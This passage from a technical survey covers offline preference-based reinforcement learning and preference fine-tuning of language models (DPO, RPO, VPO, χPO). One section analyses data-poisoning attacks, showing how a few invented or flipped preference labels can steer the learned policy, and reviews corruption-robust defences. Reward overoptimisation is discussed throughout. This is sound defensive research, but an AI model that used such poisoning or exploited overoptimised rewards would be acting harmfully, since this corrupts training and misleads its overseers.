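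The second rule, information gain, is the uncertainty of the networks' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. Suppose half the networks give the first segment a 51% chance of being preferred and half give it 49%. The disagreement score is at its maximum, but the information gain is almost zero because every prediction is close to 50%. If the predictions are 99% and 1% instead, the information gain is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.

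In the three-trajectory example, suppose C's return relative to A was equally likely to lie anywhere between −3 and 3 before labelling, and treat B's fitted return as known. After C wins twice against A, it is better than A with probability 91% and better than B with probability 72%. The disagreement score is 0.08 for A and C, 0.20 for B and C, and practically zero for A and B, so the rule selects B and C, which have not been compared. If C is worse than A by 1, B wins that comparison 88% of the time. Two wins for B lower C's fitted return to about 0.5, and even the greedy learner then picks B. Random pairing would need about 250 queries to compare B with C twice.

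An ensemble of networks can miss this opportunity. Both existing labels favour C, so all the networks may rank C first. The disagreement score would then be zero, even though the ranking is based on only two labels.

Shin and colleagues tested the rules on the five datasets where uninformative rewards had failed. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

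| Dataset | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium-sized maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Half-cheetah, random logs | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

They conclude that choosing pairs by disagreement beats choosing them at random on all five, but the traffic result contradicts this. The method of measuring uncertainty also matters. When they replaced the ensemble with a single network and switched off random units to vary its predictions, the selected pairs did worse than random ones in nine of ten cases.

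### Asking which policy is best

Choosing the pairs on which reward models disagree most can waste labels on behaviour that no good policy would produce. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four actions. Two end the episode with a reward that could be anywhere between −1 and 1. The other two give no immediate reward but lead to states with high returns. The reward models disagree most about the first two, but comparing them doesn't help, because the best policy takes neither.

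Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose queries by looking at policies. Their method, Sim-OPRL, shows people simulated trajectories instead of logged ones:

1. Fit a transition model to the logs, and make it pessimistic where the logs give little information.
2. For each reward model that is still compatible with the labels, find the best policy under those transitions.
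3. From these candidates, choose the two policies whose trajectories produce the most uncertain comparison.
4. Simulate one trajectory from each, ask a person to compare them, and update the reward models.

The method is optimistic about rewards while it collects labels, keeping a policy as a candidate if any plausible reward makes it best. It is pessimistic about transitions throughout, because labels on unreliable simulations are of little use. When it chooses the final policy, it is pessimistic about rewards too.

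With $M$ labels, the reward part of the error bound is

$$2\alpha_{\mathrm q}\,\kappa\,C_r\sqrt{\frac{c\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{M}}\ \text{ for logged pairs,}\qquad 2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{M}}\ \text{ for simulated pairs.}$$

The factor $\alpha_{\mathrm q}$ is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for pairs chosen by uncertainty. Simulation removes the coverage coefficient $C_r$, because the learner can generate the trajectories the logs lack. In the two-drug example, no logged patient switched drugs, but a simulator can produce both ways of switching, and comparing them helps tell reward model P from Q. But if switching affects patients in a way the recorded state doesn't capture, the clinicians will be comparing outcomes that would never occur.

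The transition error $\varepsilon_T$ remains no matter how many labels the learner collects. To reach a total error of $\varepsilon$, the learner needs a number of labels proportional to $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$. It needs four times as many labels as with a perfect model if $\varepsilon_T$ is half of $\varepsilon$, and a hundred times as many if $\varepsilon_T$ is 90% of $\varepsilon$.

Pace and colleagues counted how many queries each method needed to come within 20 points of the optimal policy on a 100-point scale. The last column shows an online method that can act in the real environment.

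| Task | Random logged pairs | Uncertain logged pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small constructed example | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Half-cheetah, random logs | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The savings over uncertain logged pairs are between 23% and 30% on the three middle tasks and 65% on the sepsis task. On the small constructed example, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed pessimism from the final policy or from the simulated transitions. This tests pessimism more directly than the robot experiments do, but it is a single example built to show that pessimism matters.

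The exact method measures the width of a confidence set, which Kang and Oh call intractable for general reward and transition models. In their experiments, Pace and colleagues instead measured disagreement among a few networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### OPRIDE and its ten queries

OPRIDE also looks for the best policy, but it shows people only logged segments. It trains several reward networks on resampled labels and then runs IQL with each one to obtain several value functions $V_i$. The next query is the logged pair that maximises

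$$\Big|\big[V_i(\tau^1)-V_i(\tau^0)\big]-\big[V_j(\tau^1)-V_j(\tau^0)\big]\Big|$$

over pairs of segments and pairs of value functions. If one value function rates $\tau^1$ above $\tau^0$ by 4 and another rates it below by 2, the score is 6. Using values instead of rewards directs the queries to disagreements that affect long-term returns.

OPRIDE guards against overoptimisation by varying the discount factor $\gamma$. In each training batch, it lowers $\gamma$ for the logged actions whose value estimates vary most. For example, a next state valued at 10 adds 9.9 to an action's value at the normal $\gamma=0.99$, but only 7 if $\gamma$ is lowered to 0.7. Overestimated future values therefore influence the policy less.

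This safeguard would not help with trajectory C, because a one-step problem has no future to discount. It also penalises a fixed share of each batch, however many labels there are. In tests by Yang, Hu and colleagues, a share of 30% worked best. On a task in which a robot arm picks objects from a bin, the score was 93 at 30%, 71 at 10% and 73 at 50%. As with ATAC's $\beta$, choosing the share by comparing scores requires a simulator.

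OPRIDE averages 61 over 24 Meta-World tasks with ten queries per task, compared with 33 for the disagreement rule of Shin and colleagues. Information directed reward learning, an earlier method that also chooses queries to learn about the best policy, averages 53. Much of OPRIDE's gain over the disagreement rule therefore seems to come from choosing queries to learn about the best policy rather than about the reward. OPRIDE leads the earlier method by only 4 points on mazes with a four-legged robot.

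The averages for seven Meta-World tasks separate the contributions of the query rule and the safeguard.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Preference Transformer, no safeguard | 45.8 |
| Random pairs with variable discount | 58.1 |
| Reward disagreement with variable discount | 56.8 |
| OPRIDE's rule with variable discount | 83.5 |

The query rule adds about 25 points and the safeguard about 12. Yang, Hu and colleagues also claim that lowering the discount works much better than lowering uncertain rewards. But their scores for lowered rewards are identical to those they report elsewhere for a method with random queries, so the difference may come from the queries.

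Most of the benefit arrives with the first 20 labels.

| Task | 10 queries | 20 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 50.3 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| Push | 50.9 | 76.8 | 84.0 |
| Coffee push | 56.7 | 55.3 | 59.5 |
| Disassemble | 26.6 | 30.6 | 38.3 |

The push result is hard to interpret. IQL with zero rewards scored 57.5 on that task, about the same as OPRIDE's 59.1 in the main experiment. IQL with zero rewards should amount to plain imitation, yet plain imitation scored 1.2 in the query-count experiment. The sweep task gives clearer evidence that the labels help, since OPRIDE scored 78.5 there and IQL with zero rewards scored 29.0.

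OPRIDE's theory is also less secure than its average scores. Its main theorem covers a version that runs its chosen policies to collect new trajectories, which an offline learner can't do. A second theorem covers logged queries and adds an error term that depends on how well the logs cover the optimal policy's states. As stated, this theorem can't hold for all logs, because the two-drug logs fully cover the only state at each step, yet a learner can't use them to tell P from Q. Yang, Hu and colleagues omit the proof of the extra term.

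### Wrong labels and too few labels

With only ten labels, each mistake matters a lot. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong label among ten is 65%. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested OPRIDE with labels from people on five Atari games, and it scored highest on all five. But 15 people each compared 50 pairs per game, so the test doesn't show how well OPRIDE works with ten human labels.

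More labels reduce the effect of chance, but they don't remove bias. In the three-trajectory example, B beats A 73% of the time. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, B's expected win rate becomes

$$0.9\times0.73+0.1\times0.27=0.684,$$

and its estimated advantage falls from 0.99 to $\log(0.684/0.316)\approx0.77$. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.22, so the true value is still within a plausible range. With 10,000 it is 0.02, and the true value lies about ten standard errors away. A confidence set with a slack of 2 will typically exclude the true advantage after about 375 comparisons. Pessimism then loses its guarantee, because the proof requires the set to contain the true reward.

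Random flips pull the win rate towards 50%, so they do not reverse the order of B and A. They can still change the choice of policy, because they shrink large differences more than small ones. A true advantage of 3 falls to 1.83, and one of 1 falls to 0.78. For example, one treatment might always give an advantage of 1, while another gives an advantage of 3 in 40% of cases and none otherwise. The second has the higher true average, 1.2 compared with 1, but with flipped labels its average appears lower, 0.73 compared with 0.78.

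If the labels' error rate is known, the preference model can account for it, as Christiano and colleagues' model did. This doesn't work if the assumed rate is wrong, or if somebody chooses which labels to change.

### An attacker who alters the data

APPO's adversary is part of the learning algorithm, whereas an attacker tampers with the data before learning starts. The fitted reward that anchors APPO's adversary may therefore already be wrong.

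Trajectories that are rare in the data are easy for an attacker to exploit. In the example, C has two wins over A, and the pessimistic confidence-set learner switches to C once C has five. An attacker can therefore defeat both this learner and the greedy one by replacing three of the 102 comparisons with invented wins for C. To make B look worse than A, the attacker would have to flip 24 labels.

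Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues study attacks of this kind in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024). Their attacker sees the whole preference dataset and can arbitrarily change the labels and trajectories in up to a fraction $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bad}}$ of its entries. The learner knows this fraction but not which entries have changed.

The first step is a trimmed maximum-likelihood fit, which chooses the reward weights $\theta$ together with the set $S$ of labels to keep:

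$$\max_\theta\ \max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bad}})M}\ \sum_{m\in S}\log\Pr_\theta(y^m).$$

The algorithm alternates between keeping the labels that best fit the current weights and refitting the weights to those labels. If the attacker may also have changed trajectories, the algorithm first filters out outlying features.

Trimming alone is not enough to correct for wrong labels. With 10% of labels flipped at random, it discards ten of A's wins over B and raises B's estimated advantage from 0.77 to 1.15, past the true value of 0.99. If no labels were flipped, it would raise the estimate from 0.99 to 1.46, because it treats honest minority judgements as errors. It would also keep the three invented wins for C, because a high return for C fits them perfectly.

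The main protection comes from a wider confidence set. Mandal and colleagues keep every reward whose average log-likelihood per label is within

$$6\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bad}}H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{M}\log\frac{HM}{\delta}$$

of the trimmed fit, where $d$ is the number of features. More labels shrink the second term but not the first. The learner then looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable reward in the set, using an offline algorithm that tolerates corrupted data.

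In the example, with two unknown returns and 10% corruption, the first term is 0.85 per label. A model that treats every comparison as a coin toss falls 0.12 per label short of the ordinary best fit, so it belongs to the set. Under that model, no policy is better than the logs, so the cautious choice is to copy them. The first term drops below 0.12 only when corruption is under about 1.4%.

The damage an attacker can do depends on coverage. The last column shows how much the error bound falls when an already small corrupted share becomes 16 times smaller.

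| Coverage by the logged data | Error grows roughly with | Error falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bad}}$ | nearly 16 |
| Directions relevant to the target policy | $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bad}}^{1/4}$ | 2 |
| The same, with a stricter limit on thinly covered directions | $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bad}}^{1/2}$ | 4 |

These errors remain no matter how large the dataset is. The guarantees also require rewards and transitions that are linear in known features. The method behind the middle row is also impractical, because with ten features, ten steps and 1% corruption, the stated number of runs of the offline algorithm is on the order of three trillion. The stricter coverage condition allows a method that needs far fewer runs. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in preliminary grid-world simulations.

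*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to several agents that learn from corrupted comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes defences for a method that trains language models directly on preferences. It cites a proof that attackers may need to inject many false comparisons to mislead offline learning, and a newer attack that flips only a small, carefully chosen set of labels. It also describes a gap in research on defences against deliberate attacks, and lists the work of Mandal and colleagues under random noise. Their model includes a deliberate attacker, so the gap is narrower than the paper suggests.

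### When judges do not add up rewards

Honest labels can also mislead a learner if the judges don't compare sums of rewards. They may compare regret instead, as Hejna and colleagues argue.

One reply is that this kind of judgement often leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the judge gives a segment credit for ending in a more promising state than the one it started in, and let $g(s)$ be how promising state $s$ looks. A learner that assumes summed rewards will then fit $r(s,a)+g(s')-g(s)$ at each step. Over a complete episode, these terms add up to

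$$r(\tau)+g(s_{H+1})-g(s_1).$$

If all episodes start in the same state and $g$ is the same at every end point, the extra terms don't affect the ranking of policies, even if the judge is wrong about which states are promising. Adding them is another case of moving reward between steps, which Jia and colleagues found harmless.

The reply is weaker when episodes differ in length. Under the regret model, the best action scores 0 at every step, but comparisons of equal-length segments can't rule out a constant added to every step's score. If the fitted model adds 0.1 per step, a policy scores higher by delaying the goal whenever the regret from waiting is less than 0.1 per step.

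A method that assumes judges compare regret also makes errors if they actually compare returns. Suppose two segments both consist of optimal actions, but one starts next to the goal and the other starts far away. A judge who compares returns prefers the first because it collects the reward. CPL (Hejna et al.) would then make the actions in the second segment less likely, even though they were optimal. Comparing complete episodes from the same starting state largely avoids this problem.

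Some judgements fit neither model. Suppose each step in a segment is good, neutral or bad, and a judge scores the segment by its worst step. The judge prefers two good steps to two neutral ones, so if rewards are summed over steps, a good step must have a higher reward than a neutral one. But the judge is indifferent between a good step followed by a bad one and a neutral step followed by a bad one, which requires good and neutral steps to have equal rewards. No fixed rewards per step satisfy both conditions, so a confidence set of such rewards can't contain the true one.

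The more flexible models that the Preference Transformer and FREEHAND allow can represent this judge, but they usually need more data. The Meta-World comparisons of APPO with other methods can't show whether the flexibility is worth the extra data, because a program labelled the segments by comparing sums of rewards.

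## Fixed preference data in language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model on a fixed set of prompts, each with two answers and a judge's choice of the better one. This is offline PbRL with exactly known environment dynamics, so only the preference labels are in short supply.

### Answers as trajectories

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) describe this process in reinforcement learning terms in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. A complete answer is a trajectory. The behaviour policy is whichever model wrote the compared answers, often the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which has learned to imitate example answers and is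 the starting point for fine-tuning.

Appending a token always has the same result, so many analyses treat the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action. For the same reason, the learner can generate as many new answers as its computing power allows, and it lacks only a judge to compare them. FREEHAND's basic version fits this situation because it assumes known transitions.

Language model researchers call a method "online" if it samples answers from the current policy during training, even when all its labels come from a fixed dataset. A method with only fixed labels still counts as offline PbRL here, because it never receives a new judgement. Calling it a "sampling method" avoids the confusion.

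### Direct preference optimisation

The standard sampling method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the labels by maximum likelihood, then trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

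The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ controls how heavily the objective penalises this movement. Training requires generating and scoring new answers throughout, which takes a lot of compute when the reward model is itself a large language model.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes both the sampling and the reward model. Their derivation starts from the exact solution of the problem above:

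$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. IQL's policy in a one-step problem has the same form. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears from their difference. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry likelihood leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

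$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb E\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other. Apart from discounting, this is CPL's loss with every log-probability measured relative to the reference policy.

### Answers missing from the data

DPO also has CPL's weakness, since its loss depends only on the compared answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three possible answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy picks them with probabilities 45%, 45% and 10%. The dataset holds one comparison, in which the judge correctly preferred a to b.

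DPO can reduce its loss to zero by training the model never to pick b, however the remaining probability is divided between a and c. An equal split gives an average reward of 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675, so training on a correct label can make the model worse.

One might blame the example on its single label, which lets the implied reward gap grow without limit. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that the flaw remains when the fit is nearly perfect. In their construction, the reference policy can produce answers 1 and 2 but never answer 3. The DPO policy implies rewards for answers 1 and 2 that are each too low by a small amount $e$. Their difference is exactly right, so no comparison of the two can expose the error. But lower implied rewards mean lower probabilities, and the lost probability has to go somewhere:

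$$\pi(\text{answer 3})=1-e^{-e/\beta}$$

The base of the exponential is Euler's number, and the $e$ in the exponent is the error. With $\beta=0.1$ and an error of 0.01, the policy gives answer 3 a probability of about 10%.

Song and colleagues conclude that such a policy can have a value of $-\infty$, because the KL term in their objective is infinite whenever the policy can produce an output that the reference policy cannot. Measured by true reward alone, the harm in this example is at most the 10% leak multiplied by the range of rewards. The more serious problem is that real labels do not prevent a larger leak, since they constrain only differences.

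DPO can also fail on answers that the data contain. In the three-trajectory example, it ends up always picking C, as unregularised CPL did. This happens for any value of $\beta$, because DPO's implied reward has no upper bound.

### Coverage for DPO and for sampling methods

Song and colleagues formalise this difference in a theorem about coverage. Let $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ be the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all policies, prompts and answers. DPO's loss of value is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of its implied reward on answers from the reference policy. If $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is infinite, the construction with answer 3 rules out any guarantee.

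A language model gives every token some probability, so the ratio is finite in practice, but it is far too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 53 tokens, the least likely answer has a probability of at most about $10^{-249}$, so a policy that always gave this answer would have a ratio of at least $10^{249}$. DPO works as well as it does because a trained network doesn't move probability between answers arbitrarily, and the theorem leaves this out.

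RLHF needs less coverage if its reward model has a bounded output. Suppose every learned reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy pays no KL penalty and earns at least $-R'$, while no policy earns more than $R'$. The policy that RLHF chooses must score at least as well as the reference, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The guarantee then contains the largest ratio among policies within this KL limit, which is never greater than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. As Song and colleagues acknowledge, the bound on rewards is essential, because RLHF would also fail if the reward model gave answer 3 an unlimited score.

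The smaller ratio can still be very large. The formula for $\pi_r$ allows an answer to become up to $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference, which is 485 million times when $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. A policy can give an answer a 10% chance and stay within a KL of about 1 even if the reference gave that answer a chance of one in 200,000. Song and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF cannot achieve a useful guarantee from coverage of the target policy alone. The running example is consistent with this, since IQL's policy, which has the same form as $\pi_r$, mostly picked C at a temperature of 1/3.

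Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) subtracts $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from DPO's objective and estimates the KL term on answers sampled from the current policy. These samples need neither labels nor a reward model. They show when the policy has started to write answers that the reference policy would almost never write, which can't be seen from DPO's loss.

Coverage may not be the whole reason sampling methods do better. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that gaps in coverage and data quality did not convincingly explain the difference in experiments by Tang and colleagues (2024). Song and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that sampling from the current policy matters, which is compatible with both views.

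### When the state is the text so far

Jia and colleagues seem to offer DPO a much weaker requirement. Using their change of trajectory measure lemma, they bound its loss on the KL-penalised objective by the order of

$$H^{3/2}\,V_{\max}\,e^{2V_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{M}},$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of policies that DPO searches. State-action concentrability $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ replaces the trajectory ratio of earlier analyses.

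For ordinary text generation the improvement vanishes. The last state consists of the prompt and every token except the last, and the last action is the final token. Together they determine the whole answer, so for a given prompt

$$\frac{d_H^{\pi}(s_H,a_H)}{\mu_H(s_H,a_H)}=\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

The largest state-action ratio is therefore at least as large as the largest trajectory ratio. It can never be larger, so the two are equal. In the 20-step coin-toss example, treating the whole history as the state raises the state-action ratio from 2 to about a million.

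Jia and colleagues note that in the token-level setting their coefficient essentially reduces to the trajectory coefficient. They say the theorem helps in fields like robotics, where different routes can lead to the same physical state. Their result therefore does not prove that DPO on text needs only state-action coverage.

Besides a small $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, the theorem assumes that the logarithm of $\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)$ lies between $-V_{\max}/\beta$ and $V_{\max}/\beta$ for every policy in the class and every trajectory. This limits the ratio to $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, or about 22,000 for $V_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The assumption excludes the policy that leaked probability to answer 3, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the negative result of Song and colleagues.

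Learning from text may still be possible when the ratios are equal, because the coefficient that depends on the reward class can be much smaller than either ratio. In the coin-toss example with a separate reward for each step, the squared linear coefficient was 10 at 20 steps. A reward network that generalises from one text to similar ones could benefit in the same way, though nobody can calculate its coefficient.

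### The adversary inside a supervised loss

Zhan and colleagues' Lagrangian version of FREEHAND trains a policy against a reward model that must also fit the labels. Liu and colleagues add a KL penalty to that game and show that it then reduces to one ordinary loss. Their starting point is

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

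where $\mathcal L(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline policy that fixes the zero. As in APPO's game, the adversary looks for a reward model that makes the policy's advantage small. The weight $\eta$ sets how much fit it will give up to do so.

The reduction takes two steps. First, exchange the order of the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy responds to the reward. The best response is $\pi_r$, and the part of the objective that depends on the policy becomes $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. Then replace the reward with DPO's expression for it. The two terms that contain $Z_r$ cancel:

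$$\beta\log Z_r(x)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,y)]=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The reference probabilities in this expression don't depend on the policy, so the learner can drop them. It then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

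The second term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning on answers from the baseline. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO), and use the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline. Some developers had already added such a loss to DPO without a theoretical reason. In the example with answers a, b and c, the supervised loss removes the ambiguity, because the best way to raise the probability of a is to take probability away from c.

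Mei and colleagues reach the same loss from a different direction. Their method, value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), fits a reward model while penalising models under which some policy would do very well:

$$\min_r\big\{\ell(r)+\alpha\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi;r)\big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood summed over the $M$ labels, and $J_\beta$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty. The rewards must average zero under a calibration policy, which has the same role as RPO's baseline. The weights are related by $\alpha=\eta M$. When additional labels are available, VPO reverses the sign of the penalty, so the learner seeks out promising answers instead of avoiding them.

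The method works well in the three-trajectory example. With the logs as both reference and baseline, $\beta=1/3$, and $\alpha=10$, which is close to $\sqrt M$ in VPO's theorem, the learner picks B about 83% of the time, A 11% and C 6%. Two labels are too little evidence to outweigh the penalty. If C had won all of 200 comparisons, the learner would pick it almost 90% of the time with the same settings, so enough evidence can outweigh this penalty, unlike those in APPO and IQL.

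Liu and colleagues prove that, for a bounded reward class containing the true reward, the exact solution of the game falls short of any target policy by at most the order of

$$\frac{(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_r^2+1)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sqrt M},$$

where $R$ is the largest reward, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class, and $C_r$ is the coverage coefficient from FREEHAND's guarantee, with the baseline as the reference. Only the target needs coverage. But the error grows with $C_r^2$, whereas FREEHAND's grows with $C_r$, so a target that is ten times harder to cover needs 10,000 times as many labels instead of 100 times. The extra factor arises because the theorem sets $\eta$ without knowing the coverage. Dividing $\eta$ by $C_r$ would remove it, but the learner can't calculate $C_r$.

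Extending the guarantee from the game to the simple loss requires exchanging the maximum and the minimum, which isn't always valid. Liu and colleagues prove that it is valid for convex reward classes, such as rewards linear in known features. The reward functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent don't generally form a convex class, so the proof doesn't cover actual language models.

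VPO's guarantee for fixed data covers linear rewards only, and it is weaker than it first appears. Its main term depends on coverage of the best policy, but another contains the square of

$$\kappa_{\mathcal D}=\big\|\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\phi]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}[\phi]\big\|_{(\Sigma+I/M)^{-1}},$$

which measures how well the data cover the difference between the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the calibration policy. Nothing in the statement prevents $\hat\pi$ from moving in a poorly covered direction. The only general limit on $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ involves the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, so the labels may have to cover every direction. Since the losses are the same, the result of Liu and colleagues gives the better reason to trust both methods.

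### A steeper price for rare answers

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, leave DPO's structure alone and change the divergence. They argue that the KL divergence is too weak to prevent overfitting, and that the $\chi^2$-divergence measures uncertainty better:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]-1.$$

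If a reward model has a mean squared error of $\epsilon$ on answers from the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error under another policy to $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\epsilon}$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence of that policy from the reference. A $\chi^2$ penalty therefore penalises the quantity that can amplify the reward model's errors, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities.

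In the running example, the KL divergence from the logs is 0.92 for always picking B and 4.6 for always picking C, about five times as much. The $\chi^2$ divergences are 1.5 and 99, a factor of 66. FREEHAND's guarantee also required 66 times as many comparisons for C as for B.

Huang and colleagues describe their algorithm, $\chi$PO, as a one-line change to DPO. Repeating DPO's derivation shows why one line can be enough. Suppose the penalty is $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergence and half the $\chi^2$-divergence, and write $z$ for $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The best policy for a reward $r$ then satisfies

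$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+\text{a constant for each prompt},$$

so the learner only has to replace $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ in the loss. For an answer that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference, $\log z$ is 4.6 and $z+\log z$ is 104.6. A policy needs a far larger reward to justify the move.

The table compares the penalties in the running example at $\beta=1/3$, assuming C is truly worse than A by 1. In the first and last rows, C's fitted return is capped at 3.

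| Method | A | B | C | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward with KL penalty | 1% | 9% | 91% | −0.82 |
| DPO | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| RPO or VPO, $\alpha=10$ | 11% | 83% | 6% | 0.76 |
| Fitted reward with KL and $\chi^2$ penalties | 22% | 72% | 7% | 0.65 |

The result in the last row requires the cap on implied rewards. Without it, a learner trained directly on the labels would again raise C's probability to 100% because of C's two wins. The $\chi^2$ penalty also does not depend on the number of labels. At the same $\beta$, C would stay at 7% after 2,000 wins, so a learner with more labels has to lower $\beta$ to benefit from them.

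Huang and colleagues prove guarantees for $\chi$PO that depend on single-policy concentrability, and call it the first practical, general-purpose algorithm of its kind that is provably robust to overoptimisation. Two months earlier, Liu and colleagues had claimed that RPO provably mitigates overoptimisation, though their proof for the practical loss needs the convexity condition. For text, single-policy concentrability is still a ratio between probabilities of whole answers, which can be enormous for long answers.

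### Reweighting the logged pairs

Nguyen and colleagues trace DPO's overoptimisation to a penalty that fades during training. Let $\rho$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in DPO's loss. Training starts at the reference policy, where $\rho=0$, and near that point the loss is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb E[\rho]+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb E[\rho^2].$$

The second term moves the policy towards preferred answers, and the third limits this movement. If the pairs came from the current policy, the third term would push the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. But the logged pairs come from the reference policy, so the third term matches a KL penalty less closely as the policy moves away from the reference, which is when the penalty matters most.

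Their correction multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight,

$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

which counts a pair more heavily if the current policy is more likely to write it. On average over datasets, the weighted loss equals the one that fresh pairs from the current policy would give, provided both policies can produce the same answers. Products of ratios over many tokens can become extreme, so Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, but the text describes taking the smaller.)

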